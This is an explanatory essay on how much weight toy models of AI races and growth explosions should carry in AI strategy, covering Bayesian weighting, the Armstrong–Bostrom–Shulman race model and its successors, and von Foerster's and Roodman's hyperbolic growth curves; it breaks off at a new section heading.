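# How much weight toy models should carry in AI strategy and prioritization

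## What a toy model is, and what it means to give one weight

A toy model is a deliberately simple formal model with few variables and assumptions chosen for clarity. Most of its parameters are guesses because nobody has measured them. Physicists, ecologists and economists routinely use such models, as do people who work on AI strategy, the study of what governments, companies and funders should do as AI systems grow more capable. Much of the thinking in AI strategy relies on two families of model. Race models treat AI developers as players in a game who gain speed by giving up safety, as in the race-to-the-precipice model. Growth-explosion models treat AI as an input to its own improvement, using an equation in which better software makes software improve faster. People who advise on grants, laws and research plans use both families, but they disagree about how much weight the results deserve.

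"Toy" is a neutral term here. Reutlinger, Hangleiter and Hartmann (2016), in *Understanding (With) Toy Models*, list three features of a toy model: it leaves out or distorts things its builder knows to be real, it represents only a few causes, and its target is a real phenomenon. They draw no sharp boundary around the category, because simplicity and distortion come in degrees. Two models of when AI will automate AI research show the range. The AI Futures Model has 33 parameters. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at the AI-testing organisation METR, cut the number to eight in *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026). He describes the assumptions behind their values as "basically educated guesses", taken from other timelines models and from asking around. His model is therefore near the toy end of the range, though it has enough structure to produce a date.

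### What toy models compete with

A calibrated model takes its parameters from data, and its builder intends its outputs as estimates. For example, astronomers observe an asteroid's positions and velocities and use an orbital model to calculate the probability of impact. Trend extrapolation needs less theory because it projects a measured series forward without modelling what causes it. Expert judgment needs no formula. A person considers many factors and states a view.

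In GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011), Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator, defended the use of judgment. He argued that intuition draws on many kinds of past cases at once, and that a formula that includes only what its author can name and justify may be less accurate. He also acknowledged that going with one's gut can be an excuse for believing what one wants to believe, whereas outsiders can check a formula.

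Some AI forecasts mix these categories. In mid-2026 the forecasting group AI Futures published a three-parameter method for predicting when the "automated coder" will arrive, meaning an AI so useful that a leading AI company would sooner fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The method extrapolates coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up those engineers. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the group's forecasters, put present uplift at 2, assumed that the excess over 1 doubles every five months, and set the threshold at 20. The excess must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes about four and a quarter doublings, or 21 months. This has the form of a trend extrapolation, but there are hardly any measurements to extrapolate from. Kokotajlo's starting value of 2 is a judgment between a METR study that found uplift of 1.04 to 1.2 and a survey of Anthropic's staff that averaged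 4. METR thought its own result was too low because of who chose to take part.

### Four kinds of output

A model can support a claim that an effect is possible, or a claim about its direction, size, or timing. Each of these claims needs more support than the one before.

A toy model has to meet the lowest standard when it is used only to show that something is possible. The economist Thomas Schelling built a model of racial segregation in which agents of two colours stand at random on a grid, and each moves to an empty spot nearby if fewer than roughly 30% of its neighbours share its colour. After a few rounds, the agents end up in blocks of the same colour. No real city works this way, and the model leaves out income, education and much else. It still shows that strong segregation can arise among people who hold no strong racist attitudes and would prefer a mixed city. Reutlinger and colleagues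 call this kind of insight "how-possibly understanding". The assumptions behind it only have to be coherent and not too far from what people might do.

A claim about direction needs more support, because a factor that the model omits could reverse the effect. In Kwa's model, automation comes later if returns to software research diminish more steeply. That is easy to believe, since it is hard to think of an omitted factor that would make automation come sooner instead. Other claims about direction are more fragile, particularly when the effect depends on how rivals respond to one another.

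The size of a toy model's result depends on its parameter values and the exact form of its equations. Kwa assumes that human labour is the bottleneck, so automating a fraction *f* of research tasks multiplies labour on the remaining ones by 1/(1 − *f*). At Kwa's starting values of *f*, 0.25 to 0.5, the multiplier is between 1.33 and 2. It rises to 100 at 99% automation and 1,000 at 99.9%. That tenfold difference comes from less than one percentage point of automation, and no one can measure automation that finely.

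Predicting a date requires all of this plus a starting point, a forecast of the inputs and a meaningful threshold. The median date for 99% automation in Kwa's model is mid-2032, and Kwa declines to put much weight on it. Kwa also reports that changing a single parameter in the larger AI Futures Model can move the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. That parameter determines whether the length of tasks AI can complete grows faster than exponentially. Forecasters also revise their own dates. In AI Futures' *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder went from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months. A revision of that size isn't a fault in itself, since forecasters should respond to evidence, but anyone whose plan depends on the year should expect it to change again.

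Philosophers usually expect toy models to do better in less demanding uses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Models in Science* notes that they tend to do poorly at prediction and seem to serve other aims. The economist Olivier Blanchard makes a similar distinction in *On the future of macroeconomic models* (2018). He lists toy, policy and forecasting models as separate classes for separate purposes, and thinks the attempt to merge them all did harm.

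A simple model can still give accurate numbers. A model that includes only the Sun and one planet predicts the planet's orbit quite accurately because it rests on Newtonian mechanics, which generations of observers have confirmed within its domain. Race models and growth-explosion models take their mathematics from game theory and growth economics, which have no comparably well-confirmed laws about how AI companies behave or how research effort turns into better software.

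### Weight as the chance that the model is sound

The weight of a model is how far its output moves a belief or a decision away from what it would have been without the model. One way to put a number on this comes from work on catastrophic risk. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, pointed out that a report which calculates the probability of some event X really gives the probability of X on the condition that the report's argument is sound. The probability that a reader wants is

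P(X) = P(X | sound) × P(sound) + P(X | unsound) × P(unsound).

Ord and colleagues give the example of a report that puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Suppose the report's argument has a one in a thousand chance of containing a serious flaw, and the catastrophe has a one in a thousand chance of happening if the argument is flawed. The total probability is then just over one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed. They add that the correction hardly matters when the stated probability is moderate. That is true for careful science with a small chance of error, but not for a toy model that has, say, an even chance of being unsound, because half the weight in the final answer then goes to what one would believe without the model.

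If P(X | unsound) equals the reader's earlier belief in X, that belief moves by P(sound) times the gap between it and the model's answer, so P(sound) is the weight. This also means that refuting a model does not refute its conclusion, because a reader who learns that the model is unsound returns to the earlier belief, which may already have been high.

A forecast from the mid-2026 AI Futures update shows how hard it can be to infer a model's weight from a published number. The group's model gave a 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. Brendan Halstead, one of the forecasters, thought this too confident and cut the figures to 60% and 80%. Halstead did not use the soundness formula, but several sets of inputs to it would give the same result. One is an 80% chance that the model is sound, with a fallback belief of 20% by 2030 and 40% by 2035. Another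 is a 50% chance that it is sound, with fallbacks of 50% and 70%. A forecaster who trusts the model but is otherwise sceptical would therefore publish the same forecast as one who half-trusts it but expected something similar anyway.

Ord and colleagues break soundness into three parts: the background theory is adequate, the model built from it is adequate, and the calculations are correct. "Adequate" means accurate enough for the purpose at hand, so the same model can have a high P(sound) for the direction of an effect and a low one for its date. Toy models have an advantage on calculations, since a competent reader can check a few lines of algebra in an afternoon, but they are weak in the step from theory to model.

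### Weight as a ratio of variances

The soundness formula suits yes-or-no questions. For a quantity, such as a number of years, Karnofsky's 2011 post offers a rule for which Dario Amodei worked out the mathematics. Karnofsky was writing about rough estimates of how much good a charity does per dollar, which he thought donors took too literally. Start with a prior, meaning the belief held before seeing the estimate, and treat the estimate as the truth plus random error. If both follow normal curves, the combined estimate is

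prior + weight × (model's output − prior),

where

weight = prior variance / (prior variance + model error variance).

Suppose someone's prior estimate is that a milestone is 10 years off, with a standard deviation of 4 years, and a model's estimate is 2 years. If the model's error also has a standard deviation of 4 years, the model's weight is 16/(16 + 16), or one half, and the combined estimate is 6 years. If the error's standard deviation is 8 years, the model's weight is 16/(16 + 64), or one fifth, and the combined estimate is 8.4 years.

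| Model error (years) | Weight | Combined estimate (years off) | Remaining standard deviation (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.80 | 3.6 | 1.8 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 6.0 | 2.8 |
| 8 | 0.20 | 8.4 | 3.6 |
| 16 | 0.06 | 9.5 | 3.9 |

The weight depends on the reader as well as the model. Someone whose prior has a standard deviation of 8 should give the model with an error of 8 a weight of one half, and again arrives at 6 years. Karnofsky (2014), in *Modeling Extreme Model Uncertainty*, later treated the prior itself as one more model and gave shakier models less weight regardless of their results. The estimate also depends on the scale. A normal curve gives some probability to a milestone being in the past, so a forecaster may prefer to use the logarithm of the waiting time. Equal weights on 10 years and 2 years then give about 4.5 years instead of 6.

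The two definitions of weight can give very different results for extravagant claims. Take a prior centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and a model whose output is X with an error about as large as X. Karnofsky's rule gives an estimate of X/(X² + 1), which falls from about 0.01 when X is 100 to about 0.001 when X is 1,000. A soundness split that assumes a 1% chance that the model is right, and a value of zero otherwise, gives 1 and 10 for the same claims. Karnofsky took this as a reason to distrust such splits. Toby Ord replied in the comments that the split is consistent with Bayesian reasoning but uses a prior that is not normal or log-normal, which he thought correct for such cases. Ord is right about the mathematics, but someone still has to justify the 1%, and a careful user would lower it as the claim grew.

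This matters for models in which AI speeds up its own development, because their outputs can be enormous. In most runs of Kwa's model, AI efficiency rises by a factor of between a thousand and ten million by 2035. Whether that growth is surprisingly large depends, again, on the prior. Kwa assumes that efficiency was growing fivefold a year in January 2026. Nine years of growth at that rate, without any feedback, would already multiply efficiency by about two million.

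### Where the error figure comes from

A model's results don't show how likely the model is to be wrong. Ord and colleagues explain in a footnote that no argument can fully allow for the possibility that it is flawed, since that would take a further argument from outside. Many forecasting models produce a spread of results, but this spread covers only part of the possible error. Kwa's model, for example, draws its parameters from ranges and runs many times. The spread reflects doubt about the inputs to one set of equations, and leaves out the chance that the equations are wrong. Kwa would have liked to test the model on data from before 2026, but thinks this is probably not feasible, because AI automated very little research before 2025 and automation is the main thing the model describes.

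Agreement between models can justify more confidence if their mistakes are independent. AI Futures estimated when the automated coder would arrive using coding uplift, company revenue and the length of task that AI can complete. The three methods gave similar answers, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. In the example above, three independent models that each give 2 years with an error of 8 are equivalent to one model with an error of 4.6, and the combined estimate falls from 8.4 years to 6.6. If all three share the same mistakes, the estimate stays at 8.4. The AI Futures methods share the rest of the model, and the same people chose the parameters for all three. The group acknowledges that its members may have unconsciously favoured values that confirmed their existing views. The agreement seems to justify some added confidence, but much less than three independent confirmations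 would.

The weight a toy model gets in forming a belief is a matter of degree, but in a choice between two actions it matters only whether that weight passes the break-even value at which the better action changes. People can accept this arithmetic and still disagree about the inputs. One view is that toy models deserve enough weight to guide spending and policy. A second is that they are good for generating hypotheses, which other evidence then has to test. A third is that they should count for little wherever expert judgment or a measured trend is available.

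## The race-to-the-precipice model and its successors

Later models of AI races build on or dispute the one in *Racing to the Precipice*, which Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman wrote at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute in 2013 and published in *AI & Society* in 2016. The paper models how much safety developers would give up to finish first, and what would make them give up less. Its most surprising result is that teams may run a greater risk of disaster when they know more about one another's progress, though this does not hold everywhere, even in the original model.

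### How the 2013 model works

The model has *n* teams. Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and µ, with every value equally likely. Each team then chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety. Its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. That AI works with probability equal to the winning team's *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

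The number µ sets how much capability counts compared with risk-taking. A team can gain at most one point by giving up all its precautions. If µ is 10, that point is small compared with the usual gaps in capability, but if µ is 0.5, even the weakest team can overtake the strongest by being just over half a point less careful.

Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity, or how bad a rival's success is for the team. When *e* is 0, the team does not mind who wins, and when *e* is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player gains by changing only their own, in three cases that differ in what the teams know.

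In the first case, no team knows any capability, including its own. All teams then choose the same *s*, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. Suppose one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning is worth *s* to it and a rival's win is worth *s*(1 − *e*), so the extra chance is worth *se* × ε/µ. The cost is ε/*n*, because the team might have won anyway and would now win with a more dangerous AI. In equilibrium the gain and the cost are equal:

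*se*/µ = 1/*n*, so *s* = µ/(*en*).

If µ is at least *en*, teams choose complete safety. Otherwise the risk of disaster is 1 − µ/(*en*).

In the second case, which Armstrong and colleagues call private information, each team knows its own capability *x* but nobody else's. The same comparison of gain and cost gives *s* = *x*/*K*, where *K* = *e*(*n* − 1) + 1, up to a maximum of 1. Strong teams are therefore careful and weak ones are not. The most capable team always wins, so the overall risk is the average of 1 − *s* over the possible capabilities of the best team:

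risk = 1 − *n*µ/((*n* + 1)*K*) if µ is below *K*,

risk = *K*ⁿ/((*n* + 1)µⁿ) otherwise.

Under public information, the third case, every team knows every capability. What matters now is the gap ∆ between the best team and the second best. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the second team can overtake only by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − ∆, which makes a win worth about *s* − ∆. Letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*). The second team therefore has no reason to overtake as long as *s* is at most ∆/*e*, and the leader chooses exactly that level, or 1 if ∆/*e* is larger. Averaging over the possible gaps gives

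risk = 1 − µ/(*e*(*n* + 1)) if µ is below *e*,

risk = 1 − µ/(*e*(*n* + 1)) + (µ − *e*)ⁿ⁺¹/(*e*(*n* + 1)µⁿ) otherwise.

For two teams, the formulas give these risks of disaster:

| Enmity *e* | Range of capability µ | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0 | 0.19 | 0.23 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.78 | 0.67 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.70 | 0.19 |

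### When more information makes the 2013 race safer

Armstrong and colleagues state without qualification in the abstract of the 2013 paper that danger increases as teams learn more about their own and each other's capabilities. The first two rows of the table fit that claim, but in the last two, public information is safer than private information. They acknowledge this in the body and suggest encouraging teams to share information when capability and enmity are low, and to keep it secret otherwise.

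The exception applies to a wide range of cases. For any number of teams, if µ is smaller than *e*, public information is safer than private information at every enmity below 1, and equally safe at 1. With two teams and an enmity of 0.5, public information remains safer until µ reaches about 1.67, where the risk is 0.27 in both cases.

The last row of the table shows how dangerous private information can be. At an enmity of 0.1 the teams hardly mind who wins, yet the risk is 0.70. In that equilibrium each team sets its safety only slightly below its own capability, so all the scores lie between 0 and about 0.05. A strong team that became 0.05 more careful would lose to any rival, even a much weaker and less careful one, so competition keeps it from taking more care. With public information, the leader can see how much safety it can add without losing its lead, and with so little enmity the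 second team has little reason to cut safety to catch up.

One part of the information result, that complete ignorance is the safest of the three cases, holds throughout the model. But complete ignorance requires teams not to know even their own capability. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the situation in 2013, when organisations knew their resources but not how hard AI was to build. It poorly describes companies that test each new AI model and publish the scores.

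Adding teams can also either raise or lower the risk. With no information or public information, more teams always mean more risk. With private information and an enmity of 0.5, going from two teams to five raises the risk from 0.78 to 0.86 when µ is 0.5, but lowers it from 0.047 to 0.040 when µ is 4. When µ is 4, only weak teams take risks, and the best of five teams is less likely to be weak than the best of two. The effect reverses at a µ of about 3.8, where the risk is already near 5%, so the reversal matters little for anyone worried about a dangerous race.

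Lower enmity reduces the risk in all three cases, so Armstrong and colleagues recommend building trust between teams, sharing discoveries and merging projects. But in their model, sharing discoveries can also make the leader less careful by narrowing its lead. With public information, the leader's safety is ∆/*e*, where ∆ is the gap between the top two teams and *e* is their enmity. If sharing discoveries halves the gap, it must also halve the enmity to keep the leader as careful as before.

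### What later modellers took from it

The model's influence is easiest to document in later models that reuse its parts. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) calls it foundational and borrows its assumption that safety work slows a player down. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety as they compete to build artificial general intelligence. The economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh describe this second model as an enriched version of the 2013 game. Influence on policy is harder to establish, because a company that warns against racing may have got the idea from the model or from ordinary experience of competition.

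In the 2013 game, each team chooses its level of safety once and cannot react to what its rivals do. This is the biggest limitation that later modellers have tried to remove. A 2022 model by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe lets players learn more about a risky technology by waiting. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) describes the model as a mixture of a nuclear arms race, in which states weigh power against catastrophe, and a patent race, in which the first to finish gains an advantage. In 2024, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager studied how uncertainty about rivals' unequal capabilities affects investment in safety.

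### Rivals that can see each other stop

Fudenberg and Koh published two race models in 2026, and both bear on whether information is dangerous. In the first, *Racing to Ruin*, two firms advance their technology at the same speed until each decides to stop for good. Progress by the leading firm creates a hazard, meaning a chance of disaster per unit of time, and a disaster ends both firms' profits. Once both firms have stopped, the hazard disappears and they keep the profits from what they have built.

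A firm gains from continuing as long as the proportional increase in its profits from a little more progress exceeds the hazard that progress creates. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, neither goes beyond the point where these two rates are equal, because a firm that stops there knows its rival will see this and have no reason to go on.

Delay can destroy this cooperation. If news of a stop travels slowly, the firm that stops first loses ground while its rival continues to create danger, and both firms racing until disaster strikes becomes an equilibrium. In one version, a firm's own progress raises its profits at rate α, its rival's progress lowers them at rate β, the hazard is a constant λ, and firms discount the future at rate *r*. Endless racing is then an equilibrium when news arrives at a rate below

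*r*α/(λ − α + β).

With *r* = 0.1, α = 0.5, λ = 1 and β = 0.25, this is 1/15, so firms may race forever if a stop takes more than 15 units of time to detect on average. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, better information means learning sooner that a rival has stopped, and it makes the race safer. The 2013 model by Armstrong and colleagues instead varied what teams know about each other's ability.

Faster news can still do harm if firms distrust each other. Suppose each firm thinks its rival may be a type that never stops. Rational firms could both stop at the same moment, or one could stop first and count on the other to follow. Faster news makes stopping first more attractive because the other firm follows sooner. But it undermines the joint stop, because each firm loses little by continuing until it has confirmed that its rival stopped. At one level of trust in the paper's numerical example,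 the joint stop fails once the news rate passes 0.43, and stopping first is not worthwhile until the rate reaches 1.79, so every equilibrium between those rates is a race to disaster.

This exception seems narrow because, at the same parameter values, it arises only if each firm thinks its rival has roughly a 7% to 12% chance of being rational. Above that range, faster news never leaves endless racing as the only equilibrium.

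The second model, from Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (September 2026), concerns "pacing", the policy of slowing AI development to let safety work catch up. Several heads of AI companies had just endorsed the policy. Firms in the model can speed up, slow down, pause and resume. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed *g*, which is slower than a firm's top speed of 1, and there is a hazard only while the leading firm is ahead of safety knowledge. In the model, pacing means keeping level with safety knowledge.

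If the hazard is constant whenever a firm is ahead of safety, the outcome depends on how the hazard compares with two thresholds. Below (1 − *g*)(α − β), the hazard is too small for firms to sustain pacing. Above (1 − *g*)α, pacing is an equilibrium and an unconditional race is not. In between, both are equilibria, and which one occurs depends on what each firm expects the other to do.

Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that a firm can hide a new model for a time *L* before deploying it. Take α = 2, β = 1, *r* = 3 and *g* = 0.5, which they use in one of their examples, and a constant hazard of 0.9. Pacing forever is worth 0.400 per unit of current profit. Breaking away is worth 0.345 if the rival sees it at once and responds by racing, so neither firm tries. If the rival takes *L* to notice, breaking away is worth

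0.417 − 0.072 × exp(−2.4*L*),

which exceeds 0.400 once *L* is greater than about 0.61. One unit of time here is what a firm at top speed needs to advance its capability by one unit. Hidden progress therefore makes restraint harder to sustain in the range where the threat of a renewed race is what holds firms back. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators inside the companies, such as METR's, could help by shortening the lag.

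The 2013 model cannot produce this effect because its teams never get a chance to respond. In a real race that lasts for years, companies do respond, so the later models are a better guide to whether companies should reveal their internal progress. The later models still leave out some reasons for secrecy, such as the risk of theft by a third party.

### Enmity and the cost of a disaster

Fudenberg and Koh's parameter β, the rate at which a rival's progress reduces a firm's profits, resembles enmity, but raising it makes restraint easier in both of their models. In the first, it lowers the speed of news that cooperation requires. In the second, it lowers the hazard above which firms can sustain pacing. With the other values as above, raising β from 1 to 1.5 lowers this threshold from 0.5 to 0.25, so firms facing a hazard of 0.4 can sustain pacing only at the higher β.

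In the 2013 game, enmity increases the reward for finishing ahead. In these games, a higher β makes a race between equals less profitable for both firms, since each firm's progress reduces the other's profits. Both can foresee this, so they have more reason to hold back together. The result changes when rivalry also increases the reward for getting ahead. In *Racing to Ruin*'s market-share contest, the firms' stopping point moves from about 1.0 to 3.5 as the contest changes from an even split to one that favours the leader. Whether enmity is dangerous therefore depends on how it changes a player's incentives.

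Roussel and colleagues find an effect in the same direction as the 2013 model. In their model, two states each choose whether to pause or race towards superintelligence, and racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. *W* measures the winner's advantage from 0 to 1, and *C* measures the harm from losing control of a superintelligence, on a scale where a safe win is worth 1. If *C* is high enough, each state prefers to pause out of self-interest. At lower values, a joint pause and a joint race may both be stable, and which one occurs depends on trust. The leader may also pause while the state behind it races. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports a consistent result from a laboratory game, in which players who were behind chose the unsafe option more often. A smaller *W* can allow a joint pause, as can more uncertainty about whether anyone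 can build superintelligence.

The part of this result that concerns *C* already follows from the 2013 equations. If a safe win is worth 1, a rival's safe win 1 − *W* and a catastrophe −*C*, rescaling the payoffs so that a catastrophe is worth 0 gives an enmity of

*e* = *W*/(1 + *C*).

A state therefore has an enmity of only 0.1 if it gets nothing from a rival's win and thinks catastrophe is nine times as bad as its own win is good. In the 2013 model with two teams, no information and µ = 0.5, complete safety requires an enmity of 0.25 or less, which means a *C* of at least 3 when *W* is 1. Roussel and colleagues mainly add the problem of trust, which appears when players must choose between racing and pausing, with no option in between.

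In some other models, a worse catastrophe does not make players more careful. In a model by David Tan, two players decide when to deploy a dangerous technology, and a catastrophe harms both of them no matter who deploys first. That harm cancels out when a player compares going first with going second. Making the harm greater therefore deters neither player, and it widens the range of cases in which players deploy even though they expect to lose by it. Tan calls this range the "suicide region".

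The disagreement is about whether a player can reduce its own danger by holding back. In *Racing to Ruin*, a higher hazard shortens the race because stopping removes the hazard. Fudenberg and Koh also consider a hazard that continues at its current level after everyone stops. A firm then stops only when its proportional gain from more progress falls below

(growth of the hazard)/(*r* + level of the hazard).

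If *r* is 0.1 and the hazard grows by 0.02 per unit of time, a firm whose gain is 0.08 stops when the hazard is 0.1, because the expression then equals 0.10, which is more than the gain. When the hazard is 0.3, the expression equals 0.05 and the same firm continues, because it already expects to lose so much that a little more danger hardly matters. Whether public warnings about AI risk would slow a race therefore depends on whether developers think stopping would make them safer, and that can't be determined from any of these models.

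### More rivals and larger prizes

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) tests the effect of adding rivals in more detail. Each of *N* labs chooses what share of its computing power to use for making AI more capable. Slower research leaves more time for safety knowledge to build up, but a lab that finishes earlier is more likely to win a commercial prize. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of every lab.

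Gan asks how much safety a lab must gain to accept one more month of delay. The measure is cumulative hazard *H*, which corresponds to a catastrophe probability of 1 − exp(−*H*). A racing lab accepts the month only if it reduces *H* by at least

*Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π,

where *r* is the monthly discount rate, κ measures how much an earlier finish improves the odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of the industry's total value. Labs that follow a common rule accept the month if it reduces *H* by *r*. With three labs and Gan's values of 0.0025 for *r*, 0.075 for κ and 0.5 for π, the two figures are 0.083 and 0.0025.

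Each lab is more reluctant to wait when there are more labs, because it takes into account a smaller share of the danger it creates and has more rivals to take the prize from. In Gan's model, the probability of catastrophe is 53% with two labs, 75% with three and 81% with four. These levels should not carry much weight, because the 75% comes from a scenario by AI Futures, and Gan chose κ so that three racing labs would spend half their computing power on research. Gan calls the calibration illustrative.

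The direction of the effect is more robust. Gan's main version divides a fixed industry-wide hazard among the labs. If each new lab adds its own hazard, individual labs may slow down as their number grows, but total risk still rises in every case Gan calculated, from one lab to five. In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, total risk also rises with the number of firms, because splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts resources from safety to speed. *Racing to Ruin* has only two firms, but they never stop earlier than a monopolist would.

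A larger prize has a less consistent effect. In Gan's model, increasing π from 0.25 to 0.5 and then to 0.75 raises the probability of catastrophe from 49% to 75% and then to 81%. *Racing to Ruin* gives the opposite result in an example where two firms sell the same product and better technology lowers their costs. When the market-size parameter rises from 5 to 8, the firms' latest stopping point falls from 0.59 to 0.12, and at 9 they do not race at all. Firms in a large market already earn good profits, so further progress increases those profits by a smaller proportion, while a disaster would still destroy the same proportion of them.

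These results are compatible because the money goes to different firms. Gan's prize goes only to the winner, which gives every lab a reason to hurry. A larger market benefits both firms before anyone wins, so both have more to protect. Armstrong and colleagues' model has no separate parameter for the prize. Multiplying all its payoffs by the same number changes no team's choice, so a larger prize matters only if it widens the difference in payoff between winning and having a rival win.

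Gan's model also covers the case where every lab publishes its research findings immediately, which is more open than letting rivals observe each other. No lab can then get ahead, and the labs slow to the pace they would choose under a common rule. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to about 6%. In the 2013 model with public information, erasing the differences between teams has the opposite effect. The gap ∆ is then zero, so the leader's safety is zero and disaster is certain. Equal teams in that model can still win by cutting precautions, whereas Gan fixes each lab's safety effort and lets it compete only on speed. Real labs can compete in both ways, so neither result is a safe basis for publication policy. Gan also notes that real releases come late, omit some research and reach foreign rivals.

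The table shows how danger changes in five of these models when one factor increases. The models are not independent, since they borrow from one another and all derive behaviour from calculated self-interest.

| Model | More rivals | More enmity | More information | Larger prize |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | Rises, except with private information and high µ | Rises | Lowest with none; private against public depends on *e* and µ | No separate prize |
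| Fudenberg and Koh, *Racing to Ruin* | Same or higher with two firms than with one | Falls if β rises; rises if being ahead pays more | Falls, except at some low levels of trust | Falls in a larger market |
| Fudenberg and Koh, *Cooperating against Catastrophe* | Two firms only | Falls if β rises | Falls when hidden progress becomes visible sooner | Rises if a firm's own progress pays more |
| Roussel and colleagues | Two states only | Rises | Rises with certainty that superintelligence is possible | Rises if the cost of catastrophe stays the same |
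| Gan | Rises | No separate enmity | Falls if labs publish all findings at once | Rises |

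## Growth-explosion models and the assumptions that drive them

The race models largely take the speed of the technology as given and are used to study how developers behave. Growth-explosion models are meant to explain that speed through a feedback loop in which higher output makes output grow faster. This idea predates AI research on the subject, and the date in its best-known early forecast, November 2026, has passed.

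### The population curve that reached infinity in 2026

In 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot of the University of Illinois published a forecast of world population in *Science*. Biologists usually assumed that crowding slows a population's growth. Von Foerster and colleagues supposed that humans differ from fruit flies because they communicate, so a larger population can work together better against hunger and other dangers. They therefore let the growth rate rise with population *N*:

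growth rate of *N* = *a* × *N*^*B*.

If *B* is 0, this is ordinary exponential growth. If *B* is above 0, every doubling takes less time than the one before, and the curve reaches infinity after a finite time, equal to

1/(*B* × current growth rate).

Von Foerster and colleagues fitted the curve to 24 estimates of world population between the year 0 and 1958, and found a *B* of about 1. On their curve, population was growing by about 1.5% a year in 1960 and would reach infinity 67 years later. They put the date in late 2026, plus or minus five and a half years. The exact day, Friday 13 November, was a joke. *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* (Yakovenko, 2025) points out that it was von Foerster's birthday.

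The curve was fairly accurate for a generation. It gives 5.0 billion people for 1990, when there were about 5.3 billion. But it gives 6.9 billion for 2000, when there were 6.1 billion, and 27 billion for 2020. The world had about 8.3 billion people in October 2026, according to TechSpot's *A 1960 paper said human population would go infinite next month* (2026).

Writers disagree about when the fit broke. Shendruk (2026), in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, dates it to the 1990s, while *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* (2025) finds the divergence evident from the late 1970s. Both dates make sense, because the growth rate left the curve long before the total did. World population growth peaked at a little over 2% a year in the 1960s and then fell. By 1980 it was about 1.8%, below the 2.1% the curve required. The total was still above the curve,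 however, and did not fall below it until the mid-1990s. In 1987, nearly two decades after the mechanism had stopped working, Stuart Umpleby could still publish an article in *Science* titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule".

The mechanism stopped because people had fewer children. Women averaged about five children in the 1960s and average a little over two now. Von Foerster's feedback requires more people to produce more knowledge and wealth, and more wealth to produce more people. Knowledge and wealth kept growing, but richer and better-educated parents chose smaller families. The equation has no separate term for that choice, so nobody could have foreseen the change by fitting it more carefully.

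The stated error of five and a half years, like the spread of results from Kwa's model, leaves out the chance that the equation is wrong, which is why the forecast failed. The 1960 paper also calculated that Charlemagne could have predicted the date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30, which made the forecast seem to be getting more accurate over time. But Yakovenko's better data show that population before 1700 followed a slower accelerating curve, which pointed to infinity in the year 3130, and switched to the faster curve around the start of the Industrial Revolution. A careful forecaster in 1690 would have greatly underestimated population over the next three centuries, and the 1960 forecast greatly overestimated it over the next seven decades.

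Treating the paper as a plain blunder would be unfair. Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, argues that von Foerster never believed the literal date and expected people to bring their numbers under control. The 1960 paper does end by proposing a "peoplo-stat" that would cut the birth rate by about half. On that reading, the model correctly showed that the existing pattern could not last, though not what would end it or when.

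### World output and the missing growth

Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, later fitted the same kind of equation as the population curve to gross world product since 10,000 BCE, adding random shocks so that history could have gone differently. The estimate of *B* is 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. In the model, the median date for infinite output is 2047, and the probability that output never explodes is about one in 10⁶⁹.

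Roodman did not take these results as a literal forecast, since infinite output is physically impossible. Roodman suggests instead that output may still rise enormously, most plausibly because of AI, or that the economy may collapse if it destroys something it depends on. Both possibilities fit the more modest conclusion that the world economy is less stable than two centuries of fairly steady growth suggest.

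The 2047 date is easy to challenge using the formula for the time left. If *B* is 0.55, an explosion 27 years after 2020 requires an economy that is already growing by nearly 7% a year. World output doubled between 2000 and 2019, growing about 3.7% a year. From that starting rate, the formula gives almost 50 years until output becomes infinite. Roodman's curve fits twelve thousand years of data well but fits the most recent decades badly, and any forecast has to start from those decades.

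Still, Roodman's theoretical point survives this problem. Standard growth models produce constant growth only if the modeller assumes that some input, such as technology or population, grows at a fixed rate for reasons outside the model. If every input depends on output, the economy almost always speeds up or shrinks instead of growing steadily. Population stopped responding to output in the twentieth century because people chose to have smaller families. AI could restore the link, because a company that earns more can buy more chips and run more copies of a system.

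### The feedback equation for AI software

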